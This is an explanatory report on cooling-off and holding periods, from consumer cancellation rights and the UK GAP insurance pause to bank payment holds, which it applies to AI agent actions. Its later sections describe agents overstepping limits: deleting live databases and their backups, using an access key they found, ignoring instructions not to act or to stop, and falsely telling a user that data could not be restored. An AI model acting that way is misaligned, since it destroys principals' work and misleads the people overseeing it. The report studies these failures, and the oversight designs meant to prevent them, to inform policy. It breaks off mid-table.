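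Sovern doubts that sellers fear cancellations, because they rarely happen, but an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. A stronger reason to doubt that the rule changed sellers' behavior is that many companies already let customers cancel. Of the 53 executives in the Walker survey who knew their company's practice before the rule took effect in 1974, 43 said the company had allowed cancellation, nearly always for more than three days. Only 2 percent of all respondents thought the rule had increased cancellations. The rule probably changed little for established companies. It may have had more effect on the worst sellers, but they are the least likely to answer a survey.

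The American cooling-off right costs sellers little. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that it had cost them nothing or very little. Opponents in the 1960s and 1970s had predicted that such laws would seriously harm business.

### Returns of online purchases in Europe

European online shoppers send back a much larger share of what they buy. The European Environment Agency estimated in 2024 that they return about a fifth of the clothes they order online. Clothes and shoes have to fit, so buyers return them far more often than books or electronics.

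The longer European period is probably not the main reason, since Americans also return goods readily. Sovern cites retail industry figures showing that returns, including unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns, amounted to 8.8 percent of American retail sales in 2012. The important difference is that a shopper can try on a sweater, whereas someone who has just ordered a new roof has only a contract to look at. Many European shops also accept returns for longer than the law requires, so return rates reflect shop policies as well as the legal right.

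Frequent returns make the right more expensive for traders, who have to inspect, repackage and resell the goods, often at a discount. Eidenmüller argues that other customers pay for this through higher prices, and this argument is stronger at a return rate of 20 percent than at 1 percent. In 2018 the European Commission proposed ending the right for goods that buyers had used more than necessary to test them, and letting traders inspect returned goods before refunding buyers. The European Parliament and the member states dropped both proposals.

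Returns also create waste. The European Environment Agency estimated that about a third of the clothes that online shoppers return are destroyed, because sorting and cleaning them can cost more than they are worth. Since July 2026, EU law has banned large companies from destroying unsold clothes and shoes, including returned ones, with some exceptions. The ban should reduce destruction but not transport and packaging.

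### The British pause for GAP insurance

Some newer rules delay the sale itself. The best-studied example is the rule for guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell as an extra. If a car bought for £20,000 is worth £13,000 when it is stolen, ordinary motor insurance pays £13,000 and a GAP policy can pay the other £7,000.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that GAP insurance bought from dealers was usually a bad deal. Between 2008 and 2012, only about 10 percent of what customers paid dealers for it was paid out in claims, and 59 percent of buyers had not thought about it before the day they bought it. They were also less likely to shop around than buyers of the four other types of add-on insurance the FCA had studied (FCA, 2015). From September 2015, the FCA required dealers to tell customers in writing that they could buy GAP insurance elsewhere, along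 with other information, and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer who wanted the policy sooner could contact the dealer and complete the purchase the next day.

Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, analyzed sales records from 41 firms. They were judging a rule made by their own employer, the FCA, but reported that it had achieved less than the FCA expected. The table gives annual figures, with prices adjusted for inflation.

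| | Year before the rule | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold by dealers | 1,012,000 | 946,000 | 996,000 |
| Policies sold separately | 61,000 | 85,000 | 96,000 |
| Dealer policies per 100 new vehicles | 36 | 32 | 34 |
| Average dealer price | £375 | £379 | £387 |
| Average separate price | £186 | £176 | £162 |

Dealers' sales of GAP insurance fell by 6 percent in the first year and then mostly recovered, but car finance was growing quickly, which should have increased demand. To estimate what would have happened without the rule, Brauner and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with insurance for tyres and alloy wheels as the comparison. Dealers sold both products, and sales had followed similar trends, but the rule did not apply to wheel insurance. They estimated that the rule reduced dealers' GAP sales by about 19 percent, with a range of 16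 to 23 percent.

The size of that estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Adjusting only for the number of new vehicles gives a fall of about 11 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second. A dealer who cannot complete a GAP sale on the spot also has a reason to push wheel insurance instead, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The direction of the effect is convincing, but 19 percent may be too high.

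At most 8 to 13 percent of the lost customers bought a cheaper policy elsewhere, though the FCA had expected most of them to. The rest seem to have bought no GAP insurance. The rule lowered dealers' prices by only an estimated 2 to 3 percent, and Brauner and colleagues advise caution even about that estimate. By the second year, a dealer's policy cost more than twice as much as one sold separately.

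### Whether the lost sales were mistakes

Sales records can't show whether the people who ended up without a policy were better off, but a 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers gives some indication. Among those who had intended to buy GAP insurance, remembered a delay and did not buy it, about 40 percent said they had changed their minds during the process. This group was small, but the result suggests that the rule made some people reconsider. Between a 2014 survey and the 2018 one, the share of dealers' GAP customers who had shopped around rose from 17 to 45 percent, and the share who said a persuasive salesperson was a reason for their choice fell from 78 to 32 percent. The two surveys recruited people differently, however.

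Brauner and colleagues could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the written information. Among customers who bought GAP insurance from dealers, 88 percent rated the information as useful and 76 percent the time to think. Among people who considered GAP insurance but did not buy it, 79 percent valued the time and 70 percent the information. Those who bought it elsewhere also valued the time more often. The answers from these last two groups fit the idea that the pause accounted for much of the rule's effect. But 63 percent of dealers' GAP customers thought they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Either some dealers ignored the rule, or many customers remembered the day they decided rather than the day they signed.

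The evaluation estimates that consumers gained £26 million to £28 million a year, while firms faced one-off costs of £5 million to £8 million and continuing costs of £1.4 million a year. The estimated gain is a poor measure of the pause's effect because it includes a rise in suitable purchases from dealers, from about 810,000 in the year before the rule to 941,000 in the year after. The pause is unlikely to have caused that rise, and the growth of car finance is a likelier explanation. Based on the evaluation's figures, only about £5 million of the gain seems to come from a fall in unsuitable purchases.

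The true benefit could still be large. A fall of 19 percent implies the rule prevented about 220,000 dealer sales in its first year. If half of those sales would have been mistakes, with buyers paying £375 each for cover worth a tenth of that, the rule saved consumers about £37 million. The FCA had forecast that people without cover during the pause would lose no more than £490,000 a year, but nobody measured the actual losses afterwards.

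A waiting period does not make a bad product better for the people who still buy it. The legal news service Lexis+ reports that in February 2024, 80 percent of GAP insurers agreed with the FCA to suspend sales until they had reworked the product, because the FCA still considered the policies poor value.

### Longer and shorter pauses

Australia has a longer pause for a wider range of products. In 2018, a public inquiry, the Hayne Royal Commission, found poor-value products and unfair selling in the add-on insurance market. Dealers had a strong incentive to sell this insurance because, according to the Actuaries Institute, commissions on GAP, tyre and extended warranty policies typically exceeded half the premium and could reach 80 percent.

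Since October 2021, Australian sellers have had to wait four days after selling a main product, such as a car, before selling insurance to go with it. The four days start only once the customer has received information prescribed by the regulator, ASIC (2021). The government exempted ten classes of insurance, including comprehensive motor, home and travel policies. One reason was the risk that a delay would leave people underinsured (Australian Government, 2021). Someone who drives a new car home without insurance can lose far more in four days than someone without GAP cover.

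Australia seems to have no evaluation like the British one. When the exemptions were due for review, the Australian Treasury asked insurers and others for claims ratios, cancellation rates and evidence of underinsurance (*Deferred Sales Model Class Exemptions*, 2025). In July 2026 it published draft regulations that would extend the exemptions until October 2031.

Since October 2023, the FCA has also required first-time customers of a firm selling cryptoassets such as bitcoin to wait at least 24 hours after asking to see an investment offer, and then confirm that they want to go ahead. The firm can use the time to check the customer's identity and understanding of the risks. The same reform introduced risk warnings and banned sign-up bonuses, and crypto prices have moved a great deal since, so changes in the number of crypto owners are weak evidence of the wait's effect. The FCA does not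 seem to have published a separate estimate of that effect. The wait applies only once per firm, so it does not slow existing customers who buy more in a panic.

### Who has to act for the purchase to stand

These rules differ in what happens if the buyer does nothing, as well as in length.

| Rule | Length | If the buyer does nothing | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US right to cancel | Three business days | Contract stands | Most sellers report that 2% of customers or fewer cancel |
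| EU right for online goods | 14 days from delivery | Contract stands | Buyers return about a fifth of clothes, under the law or shop policies |
| UK pause for GAP insurance | Two clear days | No sale | Dealers' sales 16–23% lower |
| Australian pause for add-on insurance | Four days | No sale | No published estimate found |
| UK wait for first-time crypto buyers | 24 hours | No sale | No published estimate found |

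The length of the period alone cannot explain these results, since a two-day pause prevented a much larger share of purchases than a three-day right undid. The products were also very different, because people usually plan a kitchen or a new roof for months, while many GAP buyers had first thought about the insurance at the dealer's desk. The measures differ too, since Sovern's sellers counted signed contracts that customers cancelled, whereas the British estimate includes people who never agreed to buy.

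GAP insurance itself allows a fairer comparison. British buyers already had at least 14 days to cancel a policy when the FCA added a two-day pause before the sale, yet dealers' sales still fell substantially. Buyers who did nothing kept their policy under the cancellation right, whereas the pause ended without a sale unless they chose to buy. This is good evidence that what happens when the buyer does nothing matters more than the number of days. The evidence would be stronger if the FCA had not introduced new written information at the same time. The pause also moved the final decision away from the dealer's desk, which might have reduced sales whatever the default. A clean test would compare it with a two-day pause after which the policy started automatically unless the customer objected.

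The European returns show that inertia does not always stop buyers from withdrawing. Keeping a pair of trousers requires no action, yet people return a great many of them. Clothes that don't fit give the buyer a reason to return them and a reminder to do so, and the refund is often large enough to justify the trip to the post office. A withdrawal right can therefore work well when the buyer learns something new and returning the product is easy. It is much less useful to someone who signed under pressure and has received nothing that would prompt them to reconsider.

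Sovern describes an early American response to this problem, a 1970 model law under which a sale at the buyer's home would not bind the buyer without a later written confirmation. Eidenmüller abandoned a similar idea because it would burden satisfied buyers.

The British pause imposes some of that burden. In the 2018 survey, 49 percent of dealers' GAP customers had decided to buy the insurance before they bought the car, and 66 percent had bought GAP insurance before. For many, the pause probably meant only a second conversation. The evaluation has no count of similar customers who never completed the purchase. But a driver who missed the dealer's policy could buy a separate one for less than half the price, so a lost sale did far less harm than a missed sterilization.

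## AI agents: usage records, tests and incidents

The laws described so far slow down a person's own decision. An AI agent makes many smaller decisions while carrying out a task, and the person who assigned the task, called the agent's principal, never sees most of them. A holding period would delay an agent's action for a set time so that someone could stop it. Waiting gives a person time to calm down or get away from a salesman, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably still misunderstand it an hour later. The delay is therefore useful mainly if a person or another program examines the action before the time runs out.

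### Actions that are hard to undo

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of the company's models and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A tool call is a single step, such as reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and had to infer from context whether each was reversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could rise as agents move into other kinds of work.

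Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If they were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. They are probably more concentrated, since an agent that answers customers sends emails all day and one that tidies code may never send any.

| Action | Possible remedy | What the remedy may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cancellation before it settles, or a refund | Fees, or a recipient who refuses to pay the money back |
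| Message | Retraction before anyone reads it | A recipient who has already read or copied it |
| Deletion | A backup or an earlier version | The loss of anything added since the backup |
| Publication | Taking the page down | Copies, and people who saw it |
| Software release | A return to the previous version | Whatever the faulty version did to users and their data |

Whether a remedy works depends on the system around the agent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action counts as restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the principal can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A deletion can meet all three conditions if there is a good backup, but is irreversible without one.

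Waghmare and Sufi's register of 536 agent tools puts 115 (21 percent) in the irreversible class. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent, because agents spend most of their time reading and searching. Classifying tools also takes considerable judgment. When Sufi reviewed the ratings of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, the reviewed ratings matched the register for 75 tools and were more serious for 67.

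In tests where someone else edited a file after the agent did, restoring a complete backup erased both the agent's change and the later work. A program that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph, but left the conflict for a person to resolve if both edits were on the same line. Recovery also varied by browser. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

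Restoring a file also does not undo its effects elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a local file that someone reverts after the software containing it has shipped to users. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, would save a snapshot before every destructive action and require human approval for external actions that no snapshot can reverse.

### Safeguards in current products

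The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before acting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that works through a task by itself but stops before a step that changes something in the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user can review and correct what it has prepared, then tell it whether to proceed. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or email account, a feature called Watch Mode also paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

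OpenAI has since put more of this into written instructions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy that sets out when the model must get the user's approval, and separate automated checks that can also interrupt the model. Notebookcheck reports that when these checks flag an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user reviews the action before the task continues. If another company's software is running the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead.

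Other products sort actions into tiers so that they interrupt the user less often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tiers in Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

1. Tools that only read or search run at once.
2. Changes to files inside the project also run at once, because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else, including most typed commands and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action.

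The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

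Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would replace routine permission prompts for individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its apps. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also uses a classifier and reports that only a small share of actions need to reach it.

Software teams have long had an engineer check a colleague's code before release, and many now do the same with agents' work. At Adobe, for example, an agent builds and tests web pages, and engineers review the finished changes. An engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* had built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to the chat service Slack for a person to review. He dropped it when auto mode appeared, but he still reviews work that affects other teams.

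A short delay that the user can cancel is much less common in agent products, though it is familiar elsewhere. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send", and Amazon's cloud service waits at least seven days before it destroys an encryption key. Amazon's delay applies to people and agents alike because the service itself enforces it. Gmail's delay exists only in its own apps, so email that an agent sends through Google's programming interface goes out without it.

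The research proposal *Right to History* (2026) makes an action that matches a rule wait for a person's answer while the agent carries on with other work. If nobody answers within a time limit, the system treats the action as rejected, whereas Gmail sends an email unless the user objects. *Task-State Governance* (2026), another proposal, adds a pause button that discards any action the agent was still preparing when the user pressed it. It also marks completed payments as irreversible, so that users don't see a misleading offer to undo them.

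An ordinary confirmation prompt differs from both kinds of hold. Nothing happens until the user answers, but there is no minimum wait, so the user can approve an action a second after the prompt appears.

### How often agents ask and users agree

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked before acting in 91.0 percent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI thinks flaws in the test made that figure too low. For the most serious actions, the rate was 100 percent for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages.

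The newer system card measures outcomes as well as whether the agent asked for confirmation. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, and compared the results with and without the confirmation policy. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended in each unwanted outcome for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
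|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI built these tests to provoke mistakes, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The policy of asking first cut unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths for Sol, which was careless without it, but by only about a third for Astra, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions making the models more cautious, whether or not they asked.

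Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to the earlier of Anthropic's two articles, and 97 percent according to the August 2026 one. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate is partly justified. Anthropic contrasts it with users' response to the plans Claude presents for approval, 39 percent of which they reject. Users seem to read plans more carefully, though they may also reject one only because they want a different approach.

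A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier usage study found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching works well when a long coding task is going in the wrong direction, but it offers little protection against a single command that deletes everything.

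### Whether people notice a dangerous action

An approval rate doesn't show how many of the approved actions were mistakes, so Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

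The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the gap is too large for these problems to fully explain. Human review also added very little to the automated review. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

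People did considerably better in a study with fewer prompts and plainer wording. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40 percent of these overreaching actions.

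Some of those approvals were not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32 percent. The rate was 35 percent for permanently deleting an old timesheet and 21 percent for announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

Yan's participants may have caught more than Anthropic's testers partly because unwanted actions were common in their study. People who see a questionable request every two or three prompts have a reason to keep reading. Real work is closer to having one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is easy to miss.

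However, fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another 35 of Yan's participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants approved actions beyond the task 67 percent of the time when the assistant asked. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group separately, and people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused.

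Extra time to review an agent's work may not help people who don't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Those who missed defects were often highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

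The automated review classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had done or tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as one to clean up some code, as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

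Records of real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Incidents

In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and reports that the agent found an access key in the code during a routine task, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups as well.

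Nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds unless they were already expecting trouble. If the service storing the database had held the deletion for a day and emailed the owner, the owner would have had a good chance of stopping it, because the task did not require deleting a database. Without the email, the delay would only have postponed the loss. The hold would also have had to cover the backups.

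In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy, and backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The wording of a notice would have mattered more here than the length of the hold. If the notice had repeated the agent's own belief, such as "resetting the test database", it would have looked harmless however long the hold lasted. A notice that took the database's name and record count directly from the server might have exposed the mistake immediately.

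In an earlier incident, in July 2025, an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the investor Jason Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but it could. A hold of several hours before the deletion would probably have been long enough for Lemkin to see a notice of it, because he was using the agent every day and the notice would have stood out during a freeze on all changes.

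A user can see what an agent is doing and still lack a reliable way to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A hold on the deletions would have helped her only if she could have canceled them without the agent's cooperation.

Even a working stop button is less useful when an agent acts quickly. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files. Users may also have no reason to watch. The law professor in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes to an agent that was supposed to change page numbers.

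In some of these cases, waiting would have done very little harm. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Deleting finished footage is seldom urgent, and holding the deletion for a day and messaging the editors would have given them time to object.

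News reports overrepresent cases where every safeguard failed, so they don't show how often agents cause such losses. Anthropic describes a few of its own near misses. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran, so the outcome did not depend on anyone reading a notice in time.

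### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare what happens to agents' actions with and without a timed hold. OpenAI's tests varied whether the agent was instructed to ask for approval, and Anthropic's compared review by a person with review by a classifier. In both cases, the action could go ahead as soon as the reviewer approved it.

Waghmare and Sufi come closest to measuring the burden of pausing. They applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 points where the agent would have had to stop for approval, or about 1.6 per run. Recordings cannot show whether anyone would have caught a mistake during those pauses, or how the wait would have affected the task. Oversight research in general has the same gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of it is either controlled studies of artificial checking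 tasks or conceptual argument.

In Yan's study, participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. A one-minute hold would give people much more time to decide, but they could spend the extra 52 seconds doing something else.

A useful experiment would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of reviewing the choice, much as Imas and colleagues did with their delay-control group. Some users would get an ordinary prompt, some a hold with a notice, and some the same notice with no hold. The researchers would also have to count the actions users wanted that failed because of the hold, such as a booking the agent lost because the last seat sold during the wait.

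## What the record supports for holding periods on AI agent actions

A holding period on an AI agent's actions could let a user take back a hasty order, or let someone catch the agent's mistake before it takes effect. Legislatures designed most of the waiting periods described so far to address hasty decisions, but most of the reported agent failures were mistakes. The evidence from those laws therefore applies only partly to AI agents.

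### Which reasons for delay carry over

A user in a hot state might tell an agent late at night to send a resignation letter, or to sell every share they own while the market is falling. Doing either by hand takes some effort, which leaves a little time for second thoughts, but an agent can finish in seconds. The research on human decisions applies fairly directly to such orders. A holding period should start when the user gives the order, outlast the hot state, and end with the user seeing the order again.

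Asking the model the same question again might produce a different answer, whether it is asked immediately or an hour later. Any benefit therefore comes from asking again rather than from the delay, since the agent has no anger that fades in the meantime.

Present bias makes a holding period less effective. The user is tempted to approve without reading the notice, because reading takes effort now while a mistake causes trouble later, and a longer wait does not make the notice less tedious.

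If the problem is missing information, waiting helps only when new information arrives in the meantime. For example, an agent that has asked a supplier to confirm an order may get the reply before it pays.

Agents can also come under something like sales pressure. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Busch (2026) thinks agents may resist some tricks that work on people, such as countdown timers, but considers this unproven. He also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it transfers money or reveals private data. Waiting an hour does not remove those instructions, so the check has to come from a person or a separate program that they have not influenced.

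Of the arguments for waiting periods, the one from option value applies best to AI agents, because the information that makes waiting worthwhile can come from someone other than the agent. The principal may know that a folder holds the only copy of something, or a stranger may know that the action would hurt them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent failures, describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do with a booking system, and could not restore their place.

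### Notice, understanding and a working stop

A hold on an agent's action can prevent a mistake only if someone learns of the action in time, understands it and can stop it. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent that is unsure typically goes ahead without telling anyone, leaving no record of its guess and no chance for a person to step in. A hold creates that chance. The agent's own doubt could trigger the hold, but that trigger would miss mistakes the agent makes confidently.

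A researcher whose AI agent kept deleting her email had to end the process from her computer. By then, more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build stop controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and can't be tampered with by the agent. It also asks for milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing or pausing the agent.

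Third parties are harder to protect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving each action an identifier, so that an affected person can find the record and challenge it, and keeping the evidence long enough for them to respond. These measures help after the action, but a person who has never heard of the agent can object beforehand only if the service can identify whom the action affects. A booking system has this information and could email a member before taking them off a waiting list.

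### Bank holds on suspicious payments

British banks already hold some payments so that a person can check them for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Banks used to have until the end of the next business day to complete a payment. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let them take until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

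The bank may delay a payment only if, by the end of the first business day after receiving the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything the payer needs to do. It may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, and it must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

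The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that an unusual payment is not necessarily a suspicious one. A bank must release the money as soon as it is satisfied, rather than wait out the four days, and it will probably need staff whom customers can reach by phone or in a branch. The customer bears wider losses, such as a missed investment. The consumer group Which? had asked for notices specific enough for the payer to understand why the bank delayed the payment, and an AI agent's principal would need equally specific notices about a delayed action.

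The government said in *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* that it wanted to give banks time to "break the spell" a criminal has cast over a victim. Figures that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, gave the Treasury before the change suggest that victims usually stay deceived for longer than four days. At one large bank, victims of investment scams took an average of 53 days to report them. UK Finance later said that victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize what is happening.

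What happens during a hold matters more than how long it lasts. One customer, aged 82, wanted to send £475,000 to a friend who was deceiving her. When her bank refused, she tried to send the money from an investment account elsewhere. She gave up only after the police visited and her family talked to her. Another customer, aged 76, lost £262,000 although her bank blocked her account several times and the police came to the branch. UK Finance chose these cases to support its request for longer holds, so they are not typical, but a pause alone did not change either customer's mind.

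Banks hold very few payments. Their systems raised alerts on 0.04 to 0.2 percent of payments. One bank that was willing to hold payments for longer resolved 92 percent of its confirmed scams on the same day and about 5 percent after the next business day. The extra time therefore matters in a small share of cases, though UK Finance says these tend to involve large sums.

Another bank canceled payments it had not cleared by the end of the next business day, which happened with 38 percent of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8 percent of all alerts, and in the other 30 percent the bank never learned what happened. Some of those customers may have reconsidered, and others may have paid through another bank. The same uncertainty applies to buyers who never collect their guns.

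No study has isolated the effect of the longer hold. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that monthly losses from scams over Britain's fast payment system were about 21 percent lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. But banks became liable for reimbursing most victims in the same month. Frontier evaluated that rule and listed the delay law as outside its scope. Both rules applied to the whole market, so there was no control group.

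Criminals may have offset part of the fall by switching to scams that send money abroad, which the reimbursement rule does not cover. Losses from these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, but Frontier Economics could not tell whether criminals had switched or whether these scams would have grown anyway. Customers faced more obstacles when making risky payments but did not use the fast payment system less.

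As worded, the British power would probably cover an agent that a dishonest trader tricks into paying, but it would not cover an agent that misreads its instructions, because nobody has been dishonest.

In the British consultation, companies that start payments on a customer's behalf warned that a shop might mistake a delayed payment for a canceled one, withhold the goods, and then receive the money days later. The FCA decided not to require banks to tell these companies about a delay. An agent that wasn't told about a delay might likewise conclude that the payment had failed and pay again by another route. The design in *Right to History* avoids this by telling the agent that an action is on hold.

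Singapore relies more on fixed triggers. When a customer sets up the bank's security app on a new phone, the bank blocks risky steps, such as raising a transfer limit, for 12 hours. Since October 2025 the major banks have also held or rejected transfers that would bring a day's withdrawals to more than half the balance of an account holding at least 50,000 Singapore dollars. The 12-hour wait gives the real owner time to notice that a criminal has taken over the account. It does little for victims who make the transfer themselves. Such cases made up more than four-fifths of scams in 2024, when total losses reached a record 1.1 billion Singapore dollars. Similarly, a hold on new devices and permissions would help against a hijacked AI agent, but not against one that uses its ordinary permissions to do the wrong thing.

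### Timelocks in blockchain software

A timelock is blockchain software that publishes a change and then delays it for a fixed time, often two days or more. Anyone can inspect the change during that time. Users who dislike it can often take their money out before it takes effect, so they have protection even if nobody listens to their objections.

Publishing a change does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. In September 2021 the lending service Compound adopted an update with an error that released tens of millions of dollars in tokens to users who were not entitled to them. No one had caught the error during the public vote or the two-day timelock. The same process then delayed the fix by about a week. A rule for agents would therefore need a faster route for actions that stop harm, such as revoking a password or taking down a page.

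An emergency procedure with a shorter wait can also be exploited. In April 2022 an attacker published a harmful proposal to Beanstalk, another financial service, and waited the one day that its emergency procedure required, while the proposal remained public. The attacker then borrowed enough voting power to pass the proposal and carry it out at once, and Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

Timelocks can work when people are paying attention. In July 2024, Compound's voters narrowly approved moving about $24 million in tokens to a vault that an outside group controlled. After a public outcry, the group's leader agreed to cancel the transfer before it took effect. We can't infer from such cases how often timelocks succeed, because attacks that timelocks deter don't make the news.

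### How many actions to hold

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1 percent of them are irreversible, close to the 0.8 percent in Anthropic's usage data. If each of those 100 actions needs a two-minute review, the reviews take 3.3 hours a day. Holding every action for review would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days.

The net-value formula shows whether even the 100 holds are worth it. Suppose one action in 200 is a mistake, an irreversible mistake costs $1,000 and a reversible one $10, and reviewers earn $30 an hour, so a two-minute review costs $1. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action stopped 60 percent of the actions that went too far. At that rate, holding an irreversible action prevents an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $3 in losses. Holding a reversible one prevents an average of 3 cents in losses and also costs $1.

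The table applies these figures to a full day. In the row on urgent work, the delay makes one in ten wanted actions fail, and each failure costs $50.

| Actions on hold | Mistakes that reviewers stop | Reviewing time per day | Net value per day |
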